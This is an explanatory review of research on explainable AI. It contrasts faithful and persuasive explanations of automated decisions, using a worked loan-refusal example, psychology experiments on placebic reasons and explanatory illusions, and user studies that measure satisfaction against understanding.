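# When simple explanations of AI decisions persuade people better than faithful ones

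## What makes an explanation faithful, simple or persuasive

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to give people reasons for the outputs of AI systems. Banks, schools and public agencies use such systems when they decide on loans, grades and benefits. The affected person (someone about whom an AI system, or an official or company using one, has made a decision) often receives a sentence or two of explanation along with the result. That explanation may match how the system reached the decision, and it may satisfy the reader, but neither guarantees the other. Much of the research concerns explanations that do only one of these, because people sometimes accept a short, agreeable reason more readily than an accurate one.

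### Why the explanation is a separate product

A lender that scores applicants with a short table of points can show them the table. Many modern systems have nothing so readable. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) point out that decision makers can understand a logistic regression, a statistical model that adds up weighted factors, and defend it to shareholders and regulators. They can no longer do so with a deep neural network, which passes an application through a very large number of numerical weights, none of which is by itself a reason that an applicant would recognise. Developers therefore build the explanation separately, and it can be wrong about the system it describes.

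Mueller and colleagues cite the computer scientist Ed Felten, who named three obstacles besides complexity: confidentiality (the method is a trade secret), unreasonableness (the system uses rationally justifiable information but still produces unfair results) and injustice (people know how the system works but want to know how that fits a legal or moral code). A simpler description helps with complexity, but it may not answer the question of an applicant who thinks the rule itself is unjust.

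### Three common forms

Lenders have long used lists of influential factors to explain their decisions. US credit law requires them to give specific reasons when they turn someone down, and in practice a notice lists no more than four, such as "length of employment". *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes two ways of choosing them that official guidance suggests. The lender can compare the person with the average of applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average of all applicants. It then gives as reasons the factors on which the person falls furthest below that average.

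A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a small decision tree or a handful of if-then rules, that developers fit to imitate a complex model and then present as an explanation of it. A global surrogate covers all of the system's behaviour, while a local one covers only cases similar to a particular applicant's. LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools, work locally. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes them as simple models that learn to predict the complex system's behaviour in the region around one case. Readers often see their results as a ranked list of factors, so surrogate explanations and ranked lists overlap.

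Counterfactuals state a change that would have altered the result, such as "you would have been approved if you had earned $5,000 more". Software finds them by searching for the nearest imaginary applicant to whom the system gives a different answer. Measuring how near an applicant is requires a common scale for unlike things, such as income and time in a job. Barocas and colleagues note that a year in the job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income based on one lender's data and $10,000 based on a competitor's, so the two lenders could give the same person different advice.

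Each form suits only some questions. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) describes a fictional lender that approves employed men and employed property owners. It turns down Alice, an employed woman who owns no property. She may ask what led to the refusal, what change would alter it, and whether it was biased. Two counterfactuals are true: she would have been approved if she owned property, and she would have been approved if she were a man. A lender that tells her only the first says nothing false but hides the bias. Barocas and colleagues see this as a general hazard, because a method that selects whatever is easiest to change may conceal that a decision depended on something like race.

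### Faithful, plausible, sound, complete

A faithful explanation gives the reasons the system actually used. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing these properties and that the confusion was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge mistakes it for the model's reasoning and acts on it, which may be the worst case. They also argued that human ratings of explanations measure plausibility, not faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need an explanation.

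Plausibility also depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots its flawed reasoning.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation shorter than the system leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that a strictly faithful one will ever be found for a complex model. Soundness is how far each statement in an explanation is true of the system, and completeness is how much of what determined the decision the explanation covers. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) glosses them as "nothing but the truth" and "the whole truth", and describes the 2013 experiment by Kulesza and colleagues that brought the pair into this research. Usage varies a little. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019)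 uses completeness to mean how well an explanation generalises across the model, whereas Miller, in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), uses it to mean that the explanation identifies all the underlying causes. Miller's sense is more useful for explaining one person's refusal.

"Simple", "incomplete" and "false" mean different things when applied to explanations, though people often blur them in everyday speech. An explanation is simple if it has few parts and is easy to follow. It is incomplete if it omits something that determined the decision, and false if it says something untrue about the system. A simple explanation can be complete if the system is also simple, and even a long, detailed explanation can be false.

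Fidelity is the usual attempt to put a number on the match between explanation and system. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, write B for the system, E for the explanation used as a rule, and x for a case drawn from the population:

fidelity of E = 1 − L(E, B), where L(E, B) = 𝔼[ℓ(E(x), B(x))]

In the simplest version, ℓ is 0 when the two outputs agree and 1 when they differ, so L is the expected disagreement and fidelity is the share of cases in which the outputs match. Suppose the explanation is the rule "refuse anyone who has lived at their address for less than a year", and it gives the same answer as the lender for 940 of 1,000 applicants. The disagreement is then 0.06 and the fidelity is 0.94. These are averages, and a given applicant may be among the 60 for whom the rule and the lender give different answers.

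A worse problem is that fidelity measures only whether an explanation's answers match the system's, not whether its reasons do. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead, because correlated factors can stand in for one another. Suppose a lender's system rejects everyone born abroad, and all the foreign-born applicants, but no others, have moved recently. A rule that rejects recent movers would match the system's decision every time, even though the system doesn't use addresses. Lakkaraju and Bastani call an explanation misleading when it leads people to trust the system more or less than it deserves.

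*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* proposes a more practical test, which is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the system will do with similar cases. Researchers usually cannot observe a complex model's decision process directly, so every test relies on assumptions and none is conclusive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open problem because conclusions vary across tasks and models.

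Even a faithful explanation can mislead people who misread it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, studied text classifiers with two parts. One part highlights some words and the other classifies the text from those words alone, so the highlighted words are by construction a faithful account of what the second part used. But the highlighting can carry a code, for instance by including many commas for one verdict and few for the other, while the reader studies the words for their meaning. When they gave a separate model only the pattern of highlighting, without the text, it predicted one classifier's verdicts on film reviews 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. The pattern therefore carried information that a human reader would not think to look for, although this does not prove that the classifier used such a code.

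### One refusal, four explanations

A lender's system might approve anyone who scores 0 points or more. Ana gets −30 for having lived at her address only a short time, −20 for her income relative to the loan, −5 for a missed payment and +25 for a steady job. Her total is −30, so the lender refuses her.

The address penalty is the only one whose removal alone reverses the decision. Without it, Ana has 0 points and passes. Without the income penalty she has −10, and without the missed-payment penalty −25, so she is still refused in either case. Even with both of those penalties removed, she would have −5 and be refused.

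| What the lender tells Ana | Is it true of the system? | What does it leave out? | Result without the penalty it mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full list, with points | Yes | Nothing | 0 for the address, −10 for income, −25 for the payment |
| "Mainly your short time at this address" | Yes | Income, missed payment, job | 0 points: approved |
| "You missed a payment" | Yes | Address, income, job | −25 points: refused |
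| "You did not meet our criteria" | Yes | Every factor | It mentions none |

All four are sound. The sentence about her address is simple and incomplete, but it passes the prediction test because a reader would correctly expect an otherwise identical applicant with a long-standing address to get the loan. However, it omits that even with a long-standing address, Ana would pass with nothing to spare. She therefore can't tell from it that one more missed payment at the same penalty would get her next application rejected.

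"You missed a payment" is just as short and just as true, but it fails the test. If Ana reads it in a refusal letter, she will take it as the reason she was turned down, although she would have been refused even without the missed payment. The lender would be misleading her through its choice of which true fact to mention. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking facts, reports Chan and colleagues' more general observation that a sound claim can still mislead because readers infer more than the premises support.

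Her mistake could also last. If Ana stays at her address and pays on time for a year, her address penalty may shrink, the lender may approve her, and she will conclude that the payment was the problem. If she moves in the meantime, the lender may reject her again, and she won't know why. Barocas and colleagues warn about this second outcome, which can happen when an explanation omits something the person must leave unchanged.

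"You did not meet our criteria" has the form of an explanation but adds no information to a refusal. Psychologists call this a placebic explanation.

An honest lender can also reach different main reasons for the same refusal, depending on the comparison it uses. Suppose that applicants who only just passed averaged −25 for address, 0 for income, 0 for missed payments and +25 for their jobs. Ana falls 5 points short of them on address, 20 on income and 5 on payments. Under the US guidance, her income now comes first, although removing the income penalty would not have got her the loan. Comparing her with other applicants shows where she was weakest, while comparing her score with the pass mark shows what would have changed the result. An applicant could reasonably want to know either, but a notice that gives one "main reason" seldom makes clear which comparison it is based on.

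### Herman's distinction

Many people expect a lender to care about missed payments, and a heavy penalty for having moved recently may look odd to them. If so, Ana could find the misleading sentence the most convincing of the four.

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, names the two conflicting aims. In a descriptive strategy, the explainer fixes the kind of explanation in advance, such as a decision tree with fewer than ten levels, and finds the one with the highest possible fidelity. In a persuasive strategy, the explainer accepts lower fidelity to suit readers' preferences, knowledge or expectations. Herman counts shortening among the most common persuasive treatments, which makes "mainly your short time at this address" and "you missed a payment" similar. Ana's case is a reason to distinguish them more sharply than Herman does, because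 only one of them gives her a wrong idea of what decided her application.

Herman warns about how researchers judge explanations. They commonly ask people, who understand and trust a model better when it matches what they already expected. When those expectations are wrong, Herman argues, past some point an explanation scores better for matching the user's mistaken picture, even as it becomes less faithful. A developer who tried all four of Ana's explanations on the public and kept the favourite might well keep the one about the missed payment, without intending to deceive anyone. Publication could make this worse, because journals print the methods that score best and later researchers copy them without anyone finding out which features earned the score.

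Herman suggested two remedies. Developers could work in separate steps, first fitting the most faithful tree they can, perhaps 40 levels deep, and only then cutting it to ten for human readers. They could then check the first tree against the system without asking for anyone's opinion. Or they could write the reader's expectations openly into the formula that the software minimises, as an extra term:

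C × Σ (y_user − y_expl)²

Here y_user is the output the reader expects in each case, y_expl is the output the explanation gives, and C, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the reader trusts her own judgement over the explanation. A larger C gives the reader's beliefs more influence on the result, and the formula at least makes that influence visible. Herman admits that collecting each user's beliefs would be expensive and incomplete. She also asks, without answering, when it is unethical to make an explanation more persuasive.

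Herman's position paper had no data, but a later survey is relevant to its argument. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) reports that 698 people in the United States each read one of six scenarios and ranked six styles of explanation. About a fifth justified their rankings by naming a factor they thought important or irrelevant. For the loan refusal, this was usually income or employment, and one person wrote that no other reason mattered. The scenarios were written for the survey, so these people were judging explanations against their own beliefs about lending, much as Herman feared. But people did not always prefer simpler explanations. Overall, they ranked the complete explanation highest, and the loan refusal was the only scenario where they preferred a counterfactual or a comparison with a successful applicant.

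*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tests the mechanism more directly, in image recognition. The researchers trained classifiers on pictures of clothing that also contained a planted shortcut, such as a coloured square in the corner that went with the type of garment. Some training methods penalised the classifier when its explanation, a map of the influential pixels, highlighted areas outside the garment. These methods raised the share of the map that fell on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points once the shortcut no longer helped. Training on pictures with everything but the garment masked out raised that accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points, but improved the look of the maps less. Fidelity improved in some settings and fell in others. Dembinsky and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, by which a measure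 loses its value once people optimise for it. They judged the maps against an outline of the garment, not by whether loan applicants approved of them, so the experiment supports Herman's reasoning but doesn't show how large the effect would be in lending.

### What studies measure

User studies of explanations often reach conflicting results. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that Rong and colleagues surveyed these studies and blamed the inconsistency mainly on differences in method. A study that finds an explanation "works" may have measured any of five things.

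Explanation satisfaction is how good people say an explanation is, usually on a rating scale. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) uses a common scale, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, whose eight dimensions include comprehension, completeness and accuracy. The answers are people's opinions of the explanation, even for dimensions like accuracy. In the questionnaire in *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024), people say whether they agree that "From the explanations, I understand how the AI makes its decision". Ana could sincerely agree after reading about her missed payment.

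*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a 2022 survey by Rong and colleagues, distinguishes between trust that people report in questionnaires and trust observed in their behaviour. High trust is desirable only if the system is trustworthy.

Agreement is whether people accept the system's output. Accepting it when it is wrong is called overreliance. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's correct one 48% of the time, but people whose first answer was right also switched to a wrong one 34% of the time, which is the measure of overreliance. Liking an explanation does not always lead to agreement. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users welcomed explanations and looked at them, but the explanations did not significantly change how much of the AI's advice they accepted or how confident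 they were.

Measuring understanding requires a test with right and wrong answers, such as predicting what the system will do next, because people's own sense of their understanding is a poor substitute. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked users to work out an AI agent's goal from explanations, and their self-rated confidence and understanding did not correlate with their accuracy. The form of an explanation can also affect understanding. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested factor scores and two kinds of counterfactual, and found that only counterfactuals with a range of values, rather than a single value, improved both understanding and demonstrated trust compared with no explanation.

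Detection is whether people notice that a system is wrong or unfair. It can conflict with satisfaction. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the better explanations were at convincing users that an answer was correct, the worse users were at spotting incorrect answers. For Ana, detection would mean noticing that the lender takes 30 points from anyone who has recently moved, and asking whether it should. She could do that with the full list, but the explanation "You missed a payment" gives her no reason to try.

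An explanation can help users detect a system's errors without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random but meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better by trusting the answers that came with meaningful words, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system decided.

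## Psychology experiments on why people accept poor explanations

"You missed a payment" would mislead Ana only if she accepted it without asking whether it accounted for the refusal. Psychologists have studied that kind of acceptance since the 1970s, using favours, household devices and scientific findings rather than loans. Some of the explanations in their experiments were empty, some left out a great deal, and some contained irrelevant detail. Evidence that people tolerate one of these faults doesn't show that they tolerate the others.

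### Empty reasons at a photocopier

The best-known experiment took place in a university library in New York. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had an experimenter approach 120 people who were about to use the photocopier and ask to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, that the experimenter was in a rush. A third group heard a "placebic" reason, which gave them no new information because everyone at a photocopier has to make copies: "May I use the xerox machine, because I have to make copies?" The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages. The favour counted as small if the other person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and large if they had fewer.

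| What people heard | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Request with an empty reason | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Request with a real reason | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but made no difference for large ones. The real reason seemed to help with large favours, but the difference was not statistically significant. Langer and colleagues proposed that people follow a script of agreeing when someone asks a favour and gives a reason, unless the favour is large enough that they have a motive to listen to the reason.

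Another of their experiments more closely resembles receiving a refusal letter. They sent 40 secretaries a memo containing only a request to return it to a room that did not exist. Nine of the ten secretaries whose memo had the usual office form, a polite unsigned request, sent it back, compared with 18 of the 30 who received less usual forms. The difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction.

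Popular accounts of the photocopier study tend to leave out the results for large favours. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, criticised a business book and a news story that presented "because" as a word that persuades people whatever reason follows it. Across both sizes of favour, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with the empty one and 62.5% with the real one. The gap between no reason and the empty reason is 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11, so chance could easily have produced it. The data also do not establish that the effect disappears for large favours. The empty reason helped 33 points more with small favours than with large ones, but the standard error of that difference is 19.

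Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed outcomes. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, Folkes (1985) reported three more studies at photocopiers. In the first, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter gave a reason within her control ("I don't want to wait") than when she gave one outside it ("I feel really sick"). To respond differently to the two reasons, people must have been listening to them. The other two studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not replicate the original result, although Folkes had changed some of the conditions and wording. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Gelman points out that this is a much weaker claim than the one most readers took from their original paper.

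Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, converted the later results to Cohen's *d*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. They knew of only one direct replication, published in 2009 by Key and colleagues. It reproduced the effect, with a *d* of 0.67 for an empty reason and 0.69 for a real one, but the researchers had to exclude 34 of their 163 participants. Two looser replications produced smaller effects, and one of them reversed the original pattern, with a reason helping slightly more with requests that people thought large (0.21) than with small ones (0.15).

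Heino and colleagues also ran their own trial, in which they sent 280 Finnish vocational students daily text messages reminding them to wear an activity monitor. A randomly chosen half received messages that opened with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". Those given a reason wore the monitor for a median of 4,808 minutes, compared with 4,909 for the others, and the data ruled out an effect larger than about 0.3 in either direction. However, the students had already agreed to wear the monitor, and some may never have read the messages. An empty reason can probably persuade someone to do a small favour face to face, but the evidence for any broader effect is poor.

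### The illusion of explanatory depth

People can also be satisfied with a thin explanation because they think they understand more than they do. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

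Participants' ratings of their own knowledge fell. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, stories such as film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Gaviria and Corredor cite an effect size of 0.49, which other researchers calculated from two of the original studies.

This result has held up much better than the photocopier study. Wilson and Marsh (2023), in *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, repeated the procedure with 51 students, whose average rating dropped from 4.23 to 3.54 after they tried to explain five devices. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again in three preregistered studies with 607 people. The illusion doesn't affect everyone equally. In Wilson and Marsh's study, 65% of students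 lowered their rating for the zipper, but for the flush toilet only 39% lowered it and 31% raised it.

Researchers are less sure why the ratings fall. The usual account is that trying to explain something shows people specific gaps in their knowledge. Wilson and Marsh's results fit this, because ratings fell further when students thought they had left out important parts or had written down fewer causal links. But in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) found that people who had tried to explain a zipper also reported knowing less about how snow forms, so the attempt may make people humbler in general. Meyers and colleagues also noted that people often give lower ratings the second time they answer a question, even when nothing has happened in between. Two of their three experiments therefore included a comparison group that explained nothing, and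 explaining still lowered the ratings.

Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes lay people's understanding of how things work as coarse and full of gaps, and adds that most people overestimate how much they understand. One likely reason is that they confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce what it does. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* draws this distinction and suggests that people judge their knowledge of the parts by their knowledge of how to operate the device, which is easier to assess. Similarly, an applicant who knows what a credit score is for could wrongly believe they know how a lender calculates it.

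These experiments measure what people think they know before they explain something themselves, whereas Ana has the refusal explained to her by the lender. The findings plausibly apply to her situation too, but that is less well tested. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them, because they assume that understanding it at one level means understanding the underlying mechanism. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that faith in an authority could make this worse, since people may mistake a trusted source's shallow explanation for a deep one. If so, an incomplete reason could satisfy Ana because she never tries to work out the steps from "you missed a payment" to "refused".

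### One cause or several

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation*, tested whether people favour explanations with fewer causes even when those explanations are less probable. Participants diagnosed an alien that had two symptoms. The alien could have one disease that caused both symptoms, or two diseases that caused one each. Lombrozo told participants how common the diseases were so they could work out which diagnosis was more probable.

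Suppose the single disease affects one alien in 500, while each of the other two independently affects one in ten. One alien in 100 will then have both of those, so the pair is five times as probable as the single disease. A doctor who cared only about probability would choose the pair whenever it was even slightly more likely. Lombrozo's participants needed disproportionately strong odds before they gave up the single disease. Choosing a simple but unlikely diagnosis could also lead people to overestimate how common the disease was. A similar error about loans would lead applicants to believe that missed payments cause more refusals than they do.

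In 1993, Read and Marcus-Newhall reported that people prefer explanations with fewer causes, and Lombrozo's later work with Walker and Bonawitz extended the finding to children. The Psychonomic Society's *The Progress of Understanding Explanations* describes their example of two sick plants in oddly coloured soil. One plant had too little sun and the other had too little water. Children and adults both tended to blame the soil, which could explain why both plants were sick. Asking children to explain what they saw strengthened this tendency in five-year-olds, but not in four- or six-year-olds.

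Zemla and colleagues (2017) found the opposite with real explanations. They took 24 from a Reddit forum where people ask for plain answers to questions such as why college tuition has gone up. Each of 235 people read one and rated it. Readers gave higher quality ratings to explanations they found more complex, with a correlation of 0.49. Quality ratings correlated more strongly, at 0.64, with the number of separate root causes. In a second experiment, the researchers wrote two explanations of the same fact, each with different causes, and joined them to make a third. Of 90 participants, 75 rated the joined versions higher on average. These were also longer and more detailed, which may partly explain the higher ratings.

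Zemla and colleagues suggested a way to reconcile these findings, though they did not test it directly. It follows from Bayes' rule for judging causes from an outcome, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(causes | outcome) ∝ P(outcome | causes) × P(causes)

The first term on the right is how likely the outcome would be if the causes were present, and the second is how likely the causes are to be present. Adding another cause to an explanation can raise the first term but never the second, because two things are never more likely to be true together than either one is alone.

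The diseases in Lombrozo's experiments always produced their symptoms, so the first term was already at its maximum and extra causes could not raise it. Everyday causes are usually less reliable. If a cut in state funding gives a 50% chance of higher tuition, and rising staff costs independently give a 50% chance too, the two together give a 75% chance. The second cause makes the increase seem less surprising, so readers may prefer an explanation that includes both.

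The two groups of participants also had different tasks. Lombrozo's participants had to decide which causes were present, so the second term mattered to them. Zemla and colleagues asked theirs how good an explanation was, and those readers may have assumed that the causes were real. One of the texts attributed China's population growth partly to a falling death rate, although the rate had risen slightly. An additional cause can therefore make an explanation seem better even when that cause is false.

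Prior knowledge probably matters too. People expect several causes when they read about tuition, whereas they have no beliefs about invented alien diseases. Before reading, participants in the second experiment said how many mechanisms a good answer should have, and the averages for the six questions ranged from 3.8 to 5.7 on a seven-point scale. But these expectations do not fully explain the results, because the joined texts did well even when they contained more causes than readers had said they wanted.

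Lending looks more like tuition than like alien diseases, because most people have some idea of what lenders care about and no single factor normally guarantees a refusal. This would help explain why the people Ahn and Alikhani surveyed ranked the complete explanation highest overall. But someone who believes one missed payment is enough to get an application refused may not feel the need for a second reason.

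### The appeal of irrelevant detail

Weisberg and colleagues (2008) tested whether people would like a bad explanation more if it contained some neuroscience. Participants read about psychology findings, each followed by a good or bad explanation that either mentioned the brain or didn't. Expert participants confirmed that the added neuroscience had no bearing on the logic. *Full Stimulus Set for Study 1*, from a study of the same effect, includes a typical finding, that babies who have seen two dolls go behind a screen look longer if only one is there when the screen drops. A bad explanation in such experiments may do little more than restate the finding.

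Lay adults, students on a neuroscience course and neuroscience experts all found good explanations more satisfying than bad ones. But mentioning the brain also made explanations more satisfying to the lay adults and students, especially when the explanations were bad. The irrelevant detail made the faults in bad explanations harder to notice, even for students who had studied neuroscience for a term.

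Hopkins and colleagues (2016) found that the effect extends beyond neuroscience. Across several sciences, people preferred explanations that included irrelevant information about smaller parts or more basic processes. *Whispering sweet nothings*, a review of how salespeople undermine home-loan disclosures, calls this a "reductive allure". It also describes an experiment in which Eriksson added a mathematical formula to the abstract of a research paper. People with postgraduate degrees in maths, science or technology did not rate the abstract higher with the formula, but people with postgraduate degrees in other fields did.

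Several teams had replicated the original effect by 2016. *Replicating the 'Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations' Effect* (2024) is a single replication in one specific population and mainly refines the estimate of the effect's size. An earlier report had found that brain images make a text more credible, but Michael and colleagues (2013) tested this in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and found little or no influence. Words that resemble a deeper explanation seem to persuade people more reliably than scientific decoration such as brain images does.

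### Predictions for explanations of AI decisions

If the photocopier result carries over, a placebic explanation from an AI system should work best when little is at stake, as with a film recommendation, and should fail when someone has been denied a mortgage. This prediction has the weakest support because the original data were so noisy. People at the photocopier could also judge for themselves whether "I have to make copies" was a reason, whereas Ana can't check the lender's explanation without the points behind her score. Higher stakes would give her a motive to examine it, but she might become more suspicious and no better at spotting a misleading reason.

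The preference for fewer causes should depend on what the reader already believes. A single reason should persuade people who think it is enough to cause a refusal, while a list should work better for people who know of applicants who got loans despite the same problem. Lenders could test this by asking applicants beforehand which factors they think would lead to a refusal.

Irrelevant technical detail probably impresses applicants more than it does credit analysts. A lender could therefore make the same uninformative refusal more convincing by adding a sentence about how many variables its model uses. Every statement in the letter would be true, but Ana still would not learn that she was refused because she had lived at her address for only a short time.

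## Experiments that measure both satisfaction and understanding

Most of the psychology experiments recorded whether people accepted or liked a reason, but didn't test what they learned from it. Researchers have to measure both satisfaction and understanding to find out whether a satisfying explanation would leave Ana ignorant. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) measured both in 189 people in the United States who were learning when to claim Social Security, the state pension.

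### Empty and informative explanations of a pension choice

Claiming later brings larger but fewer monthly payments, so the best age depends largely on how long a person will live. Participants worked through ten practice cases, and after each one they saw the best age and how far off they had been. Of the three groups of 63 people, one saw nothing more. Another also got a placebic explanation, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run", which added nothing to the answer on the screen. The third got an informative explanation, such as "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later". The researchers wrote both kinds and presented them as the work of an AI agent. All participants then took a test of ten new cases without explanations, and earned a larger bonus the closer they came to the best age.

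In the test, people who had read informative explanations were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for the placebic group and 2.87 for the group without explanations. Each p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the explanations had no effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant if p is below 0.05.

| Measure | Informative vs placebic | Informative vs none | Placebic vs none |
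|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 0.0025 | 0.073 | 0.47 |
| Bonus earned | 0.0075 | 0.036 | 0.85 |
| Satisfaction with the practice | 0.45 | 0.081 | 0.61 |
| Satisfaction with the agent | 0.84 | Not asked | Not asked |
| Agent's explanatory power | 0.091 | Not asked | Not asked |

People clearly learned more from informative explanations than from placebic ones. The advantage of informative explanations over no explanation is less certain, because it was significant for the bonus but not for the error. The two measures treat large mistakes differently. A choice eight years off has a larger error than one four years off, but neither earned a bonus.

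The finding about satisfaction is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. A large p-value does not show that two groups are equal, so Shymanski and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a gap bigger than a chosen margin, in this case half a point on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction with the agent passed narrowly (p = 0.048), but two of the three statements behind that score were about enjoying the agent and only one about its explanations. Satisfaction with the practice (p = 0.25) and explanatory power (p = 0.42) did not pass. The informative group rated explanatory power 0.30 standard deviations higher. A study needs about 175 people per group to detect a difference of that size four times out of five, so some participants may have noticed that the placebic explanations were empty.

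The placebic explanations did no better than no explanation on any measure in this experiment, including satisfaction with the practice. The researchers had predicted that they would increase satisfaction.

People who made smaller errors in the test were more satisfied with the practice (a correlation of −0.39 between error and satisfaction) and rated the explanations as more powerful (−0.32). These correlations may not mean that satisfaction tracks understanding. Participants filled in the survey after seeing their error on every test answer, so they may have been rating their own success. Ana would get no such feedback on what she understood from her letter.

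### Feeling informed

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) was the first study to try the photocopier experiment on users of an AI system. Thirty people with an IT background used a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

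Nine of the ten people in the placebic group agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with all ten in the real-explanation group and only two of those who saw no explanation. Eight in the placebic group felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six in the real-explanation group, even though the placebic text did not describe that processing.

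Four of the ten people in each group given an explanation chose the salad, and nobody did in the group of ten without one. Eiband and colleagues did not test whether these differences were significant. The placebic explanation also promised that users would "reach the best result with the recommendation", and the four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. The promise may have persuaded them more than the empty "because" attached to it.

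Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested what people understood, which Eiband and colleagues had not done. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* examines whether the illusion of explanatory depth applies to AI explanations. The researchers ran a supervised study with 40 people and an online one with 107. Participants played private lenders on a website where individuals fund each other's loans. They saw 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default and coloured shading that showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered that risk. The shading came from SHAP, which takes the difference between one borrower's predicted risk and the average prediction and divides it among the borrower's characteristics. After the researchers tested participants' understanding of the system, participants rated that understanding lower than they had before.

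Some of that drop may come from answering the same question twice, as with zippers and toilets. But people can also go wrong with SHAP because each set of shares applies to one borrower, and they have to work out the general pattern themselves. The system in the study combined 100 decision trees, in which one factor can change the effect of another. A missed payment might matter a lot for self-employed borrowers and very little for salaried ones. Someone who had read accurate explanations for five salaried borrowers would then wrongly conclude that missed payments hardly count for anyone.

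### Why ratings mispredict performance

Developers who rely on ratings may choose the explanation that helps people least. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal, and it was wrong a quarter of the time. It explained its judgements either by showing four similar meals or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

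In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. Researchers call this a proxy task because it stands in for real use of the system. In the other, 102 people judged the meals themselves with the AI's advice, and 65 of them saw explanations.

| | Predicting the AI's decision | Judging the meals |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredient list (63%) |
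| Trust out of 5, similar meals | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Trust out of 5, ingredient list | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Correct when the AI erred, similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI erred, ingredient list | 41% | 48% |

The preference reversed between the two tasks. People judging meals trusted the list more and preferred it, although they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with it. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Explanations did help overall. People who saw them judged 74% of meals correctly, compared with 68% for those who saw only the AI's advice and 46% for those who had no AI.

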